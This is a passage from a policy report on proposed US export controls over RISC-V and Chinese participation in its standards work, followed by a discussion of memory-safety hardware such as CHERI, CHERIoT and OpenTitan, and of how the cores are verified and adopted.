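BIS could try the same for RISC-V. The argument might work for a supercomputer processor, since supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions, but it is hard to imagine it working for a chip that runs a dishwasher. A copy of the 2022 control would also miss most of the people it was meant for, because that control excludes published information and generally doesn't apply to Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. CSET calls regulating RISC-V "legally tenuous". Congress could pass a law to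 remove most of the doubt about BIS's powers, but the law would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### The free-speech objection

Huang argues that Americans have a constitutional right to share ideas even when rivals benefit. He compares the RISC-V standard to a dictionary, which defines words that anyone can use to write a secret document.

American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In 1999 two of the three judges on an appeal panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning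 a restriction imposed before publication.

The precedent is weaker than people often suggest. The appeals court withdrew the 1999 opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid. In an earlier case, a judge let the government control the export of encryption code on a disk, even though it had already allowed people to export the same code as a printed book. Under Part 734, a printed book of encryption code is still not subject to the regulations, while the same code in electronic form can be.

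These cases would help most against a rule requiring a licence to publish a RISC-V specification. The specification is text that explains how something works, which is closer to ordinary speech than a program is.

The law is less clear on working groups. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from giving expert advice to designated terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes, while noting that the ban didn't cover people who spoke independently. The government could draw a similar line between publishing a specification and drafting one with Huawei. But a court might ask for much better evidence of harm than the lawmakers have offered, because a chip company is not a terrorist organisation.

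A vendor that sells a confidential core would have the weakest free-speech claim. Its design files are a kind of code, but it sells them so that a customer can make a product.

| What an American does | Position now | What a ban would require | Free-speech problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a specification | Outside the EAR | A new limit on published information | Serious |
| Attends a working group with Huawei | Mostly outside the EAR | A narrower standards exemption | Uncertain |
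| Sells a small core to an unlisted Chinese chip maker | Probably needs no licence | A new licence requirement | Slight |

The acts that BIS can restrict most easily are therefore not the ones that made RISC-V available to China.

### How American firms left the telecoms standards bodies

The best evidence on what restrictions would do comes from telecoms. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei was a leading participant in the bodies that write 5G standards. Within a week, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working with Huawei on those standards. In June 2020 it replaced the licence with a standing permission to share low-level technology.

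American companies held back anyway, because they weren't sure what the permission covered and other listed firms attended the same meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) admits that companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that some bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS widened the permission in 2022, but by then it had begun listing organisations under provisions that the permission didn't cover, and by July 2024 it had listed more than 400 this way. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

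BIS eventually concluded that the danger of giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology. This is strong evidence because it comes from the agency that imposed the restrictions, but it is incomplete. BIS doesn't count the companies that withdrew or identify a standard that turned out worse for the United States, and the commenters had an obvious interest in looser rules.

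CSET says the controls forced American firms out, but BIS's account suggests that firms left meetings they were allowed to attend. A new rule aimed only at projects that Huawei helps to govern could have the same effect, since a company's lawyers may find it simpler to avoid RISC-V International altogether than to work out which conversations are legally safe.

The comparison with 5G is inexact because companies whose patents end up in a 5G standard can earn royalties from everyone who uses it, whereas members of RISC-V International license their necessary patents for free. An American company that missed RISC-V meetings would lose influence over the design, but not royalties.

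### What the meetings contain

RISC-V International's main answer to the lawmakers was that its work contains nothing secret. *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes RISC-V International as saying that its standards contain no more than the owners of proprietary instruction sets already publish. Anyone can read Intel's or Arm's manuals, but very few companies can build a competitive processor from them. ITIF gives the example of the Intel Pentium and the AMD Athlon, which had nearly identical instruction sets but completely different circuits.

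ITIF adds that companies have to give away whatever they contribute to RISC-V, so they have good reason to keep their valuable ideas out. CSIS also argues that companies use their sensitive designs only in their own cores and don't need to share them to write the standard.

This argument is convincing about documents. Supporters of restriction reply that expertise also passes between people, and the lawmakers' 2023 letter rested partly on that idea. To persuade others to adopt a new instruction, an engineer may have to explain why it would be fast in hardware or why an earlier attempt failed. Little of that explanation ends up in the manual. ITIF unintentionally supports the point when it warns that excluded American firms would no longer understand why the group had designed certain instructions the way it did. If so, Chinese engineers must also learn something by attending those discussions.

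How much Chinese companies learn is unknown. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher who opposes a ban, told Feng that RISC-V is helping them innovate faster, though without "handing them a finished product". CSIS quotes a much stronger claim from Serge Leef of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that China might now "save 20 years of engineering and catch up to Western technology overnight". That seems badly exaggerated. American industry experts consulted by ITIF thought that Chinese RISC-V designs didn't perform especially well, because companies typically need more than ten years to master turning an instruction set into a fast processor.

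### If American firms left RISC-V International

CSET, CSIS and ITIF all expect work on RISC-V to continue without American firms. CSIS draws on CSET's article, so the three predictions aren't independent, and none of the three organizations estimates how much slower the work would go. But their prediction fits the fact that half of the premier members in 2025 were Chinese, and that companies and governments in Europe, India and Brazil are also paying for RISC-V projects.

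ITIF thinks the RISC-V standard would probably split into an American version and one for the rest of the world. Companies that write compilers would then have to choose, and most would serve the larger market first. American chip makers would have to design for both versions or give up customers.

A split is possible but not inevitable, because American firms could still read and follow the specifications that others publish without having a vote on them. They would learn about new instructions later than their Chinese competitors and have no chance to object to bad ones, but this would be much less of a burden than maintaining a separate standard. A split would also affect future extensions far more than the basic instructions, which designers everywhere already use.

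CSET mentions two other possible losses. A start-up that wanted to take part in RISC-V could move abroad or incorporate there from the beginning. A larger company might go back to a proprietary instruction set that suited its products less well. CSET proposes that the government support American work on RISC-V, so that American designers benefit at least as much as Chinese ones.

### Could China write its own instruction set?

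Krste Asanović, who started RISC-V, told Feng in March 2026 that export controls on the standard made no sense because it is already online. Even if they worked, he said, China would write an open instruction set of its own, as others have done many times.

One Chinese company, Loongson, has already written its own instruction set. Loongson grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and spent years making processors for MIPS, an American instruction set. In 2021 it introduced LoongArch, a replacement that needs no foreign licence. The open-source operating system Linux and the GCC compiler both supported LoongArch by 2022. Loongson continued to develop LoongArch processors after the United States put it on the Entity List in March 2023. It has also put LoongArch into microcontrollers, including the 1C103, which it designed for driving motors.

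LoongArch supports Asanović's claim that China can do this, but Loongson developed it after about twenty years of working with MIPS, and critics have pointed out how much the two instruction sets have in common. Few other companies make cores or tools for a new instruction set at first. Most of the Chinese microcontroller makers described earlier chose RISC-V even though LoongArch was available, presumably because they wanted software and suppliers from around the world.

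So Chinese companies would lose something by leaving RISC-V, but the proposed restrictions wouldn't force them to leave. A Chinese designer could keep using the published standard and would need LoongArch only if RISC-V stopped being useful. An American withdrawal alone is unlikely to cause that.

### Is a delay worth having?

Restrictions that only delay China may still be worthwhile if the technology matters and the restrictions have few drawbacks, so their supporters don't need to show that they would stop China.

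Suppose 100 engineers, 30 of them American, could finish a set of improvements to the RISC-V compilers in a year. If the Americans left and nobody replaced them, the other 70 would need about 17 months. That five-month delay could be useful in server processors, where a new generation comes out about every two years.

But the five-month estimate assumes the Americans stop working on the compilers. If they kept working separately and published their code, Chinese engineers could download it, and most of the delay would disappear. To get the full five months, the government would have to stop Americans from publishing, which is where its legal position is weakest.

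Warner's narrower approach is easier to justify, because it would leave most open-source work alone. If American companies threatened to leave RISC-V International unless Huawei gave up its role there, the organisation would at least have to take the threat seriously. But it probably couldn't change its regulations to exclude Huawei, because the Chinese directors could block the change. It is more likely that Huawei would stay and some American companies would leave, as happened in telecoms.

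Even without a board seat, Huawei's engineers could still talk to the people who write the specifications. To prevent that, Warner's rule would also have to cover attendance, and its drawbacks would then be nearly as great as those of a broad ban on joint standards work.

### Microcontrollers

Most of the arguments for restriction concern processors that Chinese companies can't yet make well. CSIS thinks RISC-V needs at least ten more years to compete with Intel's and Arm's designs in mainstream consumer electronics, which leaves plenty of unfinished work that Americans could withhold. But RISC-V is most mature in microcontrollers, and WCH and Espressif can keep selling their RISC-V chips without a new extension from a working group.

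CSET's case for future concern doesn't apply to microcontrollers either. CSET thinks ordinary processors may one day be fast enough to come under the US controls on AI chips, because BIS doesn't intend to raise its threshold. Renesas's motor controller is so far below that threshold that its successors would take more than 40 years to reach it, even if their speed doubled every two years.

Restrictions could still slow Chinese companies in one area, processors for brakes and steering. These need years of safety certification, and American engineers with experience of that work could help. But Chinese companies can already buy a certified core from Andes, and carmakers can buy finished chips from NXP, Infineon or Renesas. Withholding this expertise would also be odd, since its purpose is to stop chips from failing while somebody is driving.

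Restrictions would burden people with no connection to China's military. Huang's products use VexRiscv, which he says was developed in the European Union, and he shares his improvements with the open-source community. Under the 2023 request, he might need a licence to discuss a bug with a Chinese contributor. He also predicts that restrictions would strengthen Arm, which he calls a near-monopoly in embedded processors.

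If he is right, a few more American chip makers would stay with Arm, and a safety condition in Arm's licences would cover slightly more of the chips they sell. Chinese chip makers, however, would have seen Washington interfere with a free standard as well as with Arm's designs, and would have even less reason to accept a condition from a foreign licensor.

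## Can safety circuitry spread on RISC-V chips without a licence to compel it?

Safety circuitry can spread on RISC-V without a licence to compel it, but so far it has spread mainly where a chip maker or a large customer wanted it. The best test case is CHERI, a memory-protection design from the University of Cambridge and the Californian research institute SRI International, because engineers have tried it on both Arm and RISC-V. Arm built a prototype but has not sold it as a product. On RISC-V, a start-up has made a microcontroller with CHERI, and a standard is well advanced but behind schedule.

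### How CHERI stops a bad write

Work on CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) began in 2010 with support from DARPA, according to Watson (2024), who leads the project at Cambridge. CHERI addresses a weakness that RISC-V International blames for most security vulnerabilities in today's software.

Programs find their data through pointers. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a memory address and doesn't limit how far from that address a program can read or write. CHERI replaces it with a "capability", which holds the address, the lowest and highest addresses the program may access through it, and permissions such as reading or writing. A hidden extra bit, the tag, marks the capability as valid.

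Suppose a motor controller stores incoming messages in a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1015 and the motor's speed limit in the next four bytes, 1016 to 1019. A faulty program copies a 20-byte message into the buffer without checking its length. On an ordinary chip, the last four bytes of the message overwrite the speed limit, which lets the sender set a new one.

With CHERI, the program's pointer to the buffer has a base of 1000 and a top of 1016. The hardware allows an access to address A only if:

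base ≤ A < top

The hardware allows the first 16 bytes. The seventeenth would go to address 1016, which isn't below the top, so the hardware blocks the write and raises an exception. The speed limit is unchanged, but someone still has to write the code that decides what the motor does after the exception.

An attacker can't get around this by editing the pointer. A program can derive a new capability only from an existing one, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. If the program writes ordinary data over a capability in memory, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working.

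The memory protection unit on a Cortex-M chip would not have caught this write, because it works in blocks of 32 bytes and the buffer and the speed limit are both in the block from 992 to 1023. A programmer could move them into separate blocks, but the unit has too few regions to protect every buffer this way.

CHERI doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do, so code with permission to change the speed limit can still set a dangerous one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof checker is supposed to catch this sort of error.

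### Arm's prototype

Arm began working with the CHERI researchers in 2014. The result was Morello, a research chip with a server-class processor, which reached users on desktop boards in 2022. The UK government supported it through the Digital Security by Design programme. Morello was meant to test how well CHERI performed on large amounts of real software, and how much of that software would need changing.

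Most programs only need recompiling to use CHERI, though those that assume a pointer has a certain size may need small changes. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system, has more than 10,000 software packages that use CHERI throughout, according to RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*.

The main drawback is that pointers double in size, from 64 bits to 128 plus the tag. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), which measures Morello's performance, reports that this halves the capacity of the processor's cache, its small fast memory, for programs that consist largely of pointers. A 64-byte cache line holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities. The paper also found that Morello loads single capabilities efficiently but loses more time when several parts of a program update them at once. These results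 come from a large prototype running databases, so they are a poor guide to a motor controller, which usually has a much simpler memory system.

Arm never turned Morello into a commercial product. *[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, a proposal to add CHERI to the LLVM compiler, describes Morello as a prototype of which few were made. Watson (2025), in *Progress of CHERI*, lists Arm among the funders of Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre, so the company still has some interest. But Arm, the company best placed to put CHERI into billions of chips, has so far decided not to, and nobody else can add it to a Cortex-M core without Arm's agreement.

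### The microcontroller version

Microsoft didn't need anyone's agreement to try CHERI on a small RISC-V chip. Its researchers took Ibex, the free core that OpenTitan also uses, and added CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices. Microsoft announced the core in September 2022 and published the design five months later. An open-source community now develops CHERIoT and released a stable version of the specification in November 2025.

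CHERIoT can divide firmware into many compartments isolated from each other, whereas TrustZone gives a Cortex-M chip one secure area for everything. CHERIoT also stops a program from using memory it has already freed. The original paper, *CHERIoT*, reports that a prototype did all this within the memory, power and response-time limits of small devices.

The best figures for its cost in silicon come from *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025), by engineers at lowRISC, which maintains Ibex. PMP is RISC-V's ordinary memory protection unit. The engineers measured area in gate equivalents, the size of one simple logic gate:

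| Addition to the Ibex core | Extra gate equivalents | Growth of the core | Growth of a whole security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary protection, 16 regions | 24,000 | 42% | about 0.6% |
| CHERIoT | 33,000 | 57% | about 1% |

The last column is an estimate for OpenTitan, which is much bigger than a motor controller, so the proportion would be higher on a cheap chip. As a rough illustration, suppose each gate equivalent takes up 0.8 square micrometres, as on a 45-nanometre process, and finished silicon costs 5 cents per square millimetre. CHERIoT's 33,000 gate equivalents would then cost about 0.13 cents, just over 1% of the price of WCH's 10-cent microcontroller. Many microcontrollers use older processes, on which the circuit would be several times larger.

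Memory could be the tighter limit. On a 32-bit chip, each pointer grows from four bytes to eight, so firmware that stored 500 pointers would need another 2,000 bytes. That is about an eighth of the working memory in Renesas's RISC-V motor controller and nearly all of it in WCH's cheapest chip.

Silicon area alone probably doesn't explain why small chips have so little protection. Andrew Huang, the designer who opposed US restrictions on RISC-V, has made a mostly open chip called the Baochip-1x. In bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, he writes that small systems still follow a 1990s pattern, with one flat memory and no isolation between programs, even though the logic area of a modern chip has more empty space than working gates.

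All code on a CHERIoT chip has to use capabilities, so programmers can't ignore the feature as they can memory protection units, which Tan and colleagues found switched off in nearly all real firmware. The larger RISC-V version of CHERI is more permissive because its optional compatibility mode lets a chip run old programs unchanged, with little of the protection.

### Chips announced and chips made

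SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up, is the only company known to have made a CHERIoT chip. It had received its first ICENI microcontrollers from the factory by March 2026. CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) gives their top speed as 250 megahertz. David Chisnall, a co-founder of SCI, is closely involved in CHERIoT, and the post discloses its author's stake in the company.

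ICENI has taken longer than SCI hoped. In April 2025 lowRISC (2025) expected it to be on sale that year, but by November the plan was to begin mass production in 2026. SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to increase production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). Two months later Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described the company as developing the ICENI range, so large shipments had probably not begun.

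| Hardware with CHERI | Instruction set | State |
|---|---|---|
| Morello, from Arm | Arm | Research boards since 2022, no product |
| Sonata, from lowRISC | RISC-V | Development board that simulates a CHERIoT chip |
| ICENI, from SCI | RISC-V | First chips by March 2026 |
| Secure microcontroller, from EnSilica | RISC-V | Planned, with a core from Codasip |

The last entry is now less certain. EnSilica, a British chip company, licensed its CHERI core from Codasip, but in April 2026 the US chip maker Onsemi bought Codasip's core-design business. According to XPU.pub's *Codasip Pivots Away from RISC-V IP*, Codasip will now sell CHERI chips and license the security technology. Makers of long-lived equipment have the same reason to hesitate here as they do with China's RISC-V start-ups.

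*CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) gives interim results on what is slowing CHERI's adoption. A shortage of chips and of basic support for them ranked first, followed by the lack of a standard and of a supply chain.

### A standard that keeps slipping

RISC-V International is making CHERI an official part of the instruction set. It originally planned to freeze the text in June 2025, after which only serious errors would justify a change, and to ratify it that August. In *CHERI Standardisation Status*, Kurd (2026) of Codasip hoped in April 2026 for ratification in the third quarter of that year. RISC-V International's architecture reviewers were still reviewing the draft at the time.

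A third-quarter date now looks too optimistic as well. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists no vote to freeze or ratify CHERI up to mid-August 2026. A 30-day public review and the two approval votes must follow a freeze, so ratification has probably slipped into 2027.

Much of the delay is technical. Reviewers asked for simpler error handling and new names for the instructions, and in April they had yet to confirm how a chip should declare which capability format it uses. That declaration matters for microcontrollers because a 32-bit chip has too few spare bits for a single format to suit everybody. A controller with a few megabytes of memory needs a different compromise from a processor with many gigabytes. Political opposition doesn't seem to be the reason for the delay. In the summer, 20 members of the steering committee voted to give the CHERI group another year, none objected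 and three abstained.

Some compiler writers have started work before the freeze. In May 2026 LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added most of the basic instructions from the current draft. The draft also includes CHERIoT as an extension, so a chip like ICENI should eventually be able to share tools with larger CHERI processors.

### OpenTitan and the large buyer

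OpenTitan, the open security chip, has got further than CHERI. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March 2026 that the chip, made by Nuvoton, was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. Reaching that point had taken seven years. Google also planned to put OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026. OpenTitan's timeline records that Rivos, another chip company, had produced a security chip from a second version of the design by October 2025.

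Google could put a secure boot chip into these laptops without a licence condition because it helped design the chip and sets the requirements for Chromebooks. Other companies can now reuse the work, and some of the circuits are already used in Caliptra, a separate security project. The maker of a cheap pump controller could reuse them too, but it has no customer like Google requiring it to.

### What outsiders can prove about an open core

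Engineers describe a processor's circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which states what every part of the chip does on each tick of its clock. Arm published the instruction manual for Morello but keeps the RTL of its commercial cores confidential. Licensees and hired laboratories may see some of it, and everyone else has to take their word or test finished chips.

Testing can't cover every case. A single instruction that combines two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a chip that tried 250 million of them a second would need more than 2,300 years to try them all. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a statement about the RTL holds for every input and every state the circuit can reach, but only people who have the RTL can do this.

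Two research teams have done this for CHERIoT-Ibex, the core inside ICENI, and they proved different things. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks security directly, using four properties to establish that a program can neither learn nor change data in memory for which it holds no capability. This approach doesn't need a full description of the instruction set, so it can't show that the core adds numbers correctly. The team used one workstation with a high-end desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. They ran the proof in a commercial tool from Siemens, so anyone repeating it with that tool would need a licence.

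*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) compares the core with the official CHERIoT specification, which its designers wrote in a form that computers can process. It proves that the core always reads and writes memory exactly as the specification requires, and that it never gets stuck. This result is broader, but it depends on the specification being right. If the specification let a program widen its own bounds, a core that matched it would too. The CHERIoT project has therefore also published proofs about the specification.

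Verification is not free in either paper. The computer is cheap, but people who know both processor design and proof tools are scarce. Ibex is also a small core, and engineers are now attempting end-to-end proofs for a larger one, CVA6-CHERI. That core is part of an open reference design, which Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *Mocha*, presents as a possible model for the RISC-V standard.

Arm could commission proofs like these for its own cores, and may have better engineers. With an open core, though, a regulator or a sceptical customer can rerun the proof, look for assumptions that don't hold, and check that a later version still passes. A chip maker can also start from a verified core without paying to verify it again, as long as it doesn't change the verified parts. If the specification is open but the core is closed, outsiders know what the chip should do but can't prove that it does.

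### From the design to the chip

A proof about RTL code doesn't establish that the chip in a pump matches that code. Software converts the code into gates and wires, which a factory then prints in silicon, and the chip maker may change settings before shipping. An error or deliberate alteration at any of these stages can make the chip faulty even if the proof is correct. Other tools can compare the gates with the original code, but the manufactured chip has to be inspected or tested.

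The voltage attack on secure boot could also work against a proven core, for example by setting the tag on an invalid capability, which the proof assumes is impossible. RISC-V International acknowledges in its draft that the hardware won't detect every corrupted capability. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) studies such attacks by injecting faults into an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. This is cheaper than attacking real chips but doesn't show how a particular chip would respond.

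OpenTitan's design is open to inspection, and its physical chips have also been tested. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, attacked engineering samples and production chips before they went into servers and Chromebooks. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the work led to several measures to harden the design. Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton worked with the institute, so they knew about the tests in advance, and good results for some chips can't guarantee every later batch. Closed chips can go through the same laboratory tests, but other OpenTitan manufacturers can see and reuse the fixes.

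### Anyone may leave it out

Ratifying CHERI would give chip makers a stable definition to build to and make it easier to write compilers and operating systems for it, but would not oblige anyone to use it. The draft makes CHERI a new base instruction set, called Y, alongside the existing bases, which designers can keep using. RISC-V International also intends to list CHERI microcontrollers in a separate profile, so the ordinary microcontroller profile won't require CHERI.

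A separate profile is still useful to a buyer, who could name it in a purchase contract instead of describing the protection. The CHERI Research Centre is working with the European standards body ETSI on definitions and assurance levels for memory safety, which buyers and regulators could apply to any design. In November 2025, the UK government announced £21 million to help commercialise CHERI. That may bring more CHERI chips to market, but the firms most likely to adopt them already care about security, and buyers of WCH's cheapest chips have little reason to.

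Buyers, or the law where the products are sold, would have to require the circuitry. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, covers connected products whatever core they contain. Its annex, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, lists "microcontrollers with security-related functionalities" among the important products that face stricter assessment. The Act requires security appropriate to the risks, so a manufacturer can comply without CHERI. Flaherty reports in *Renesas certifies three microcontroller families for CRA European cyber resilience* that Renesas has already put three Arm-based families with TrustZone through a certification scheme adapted to the Act.
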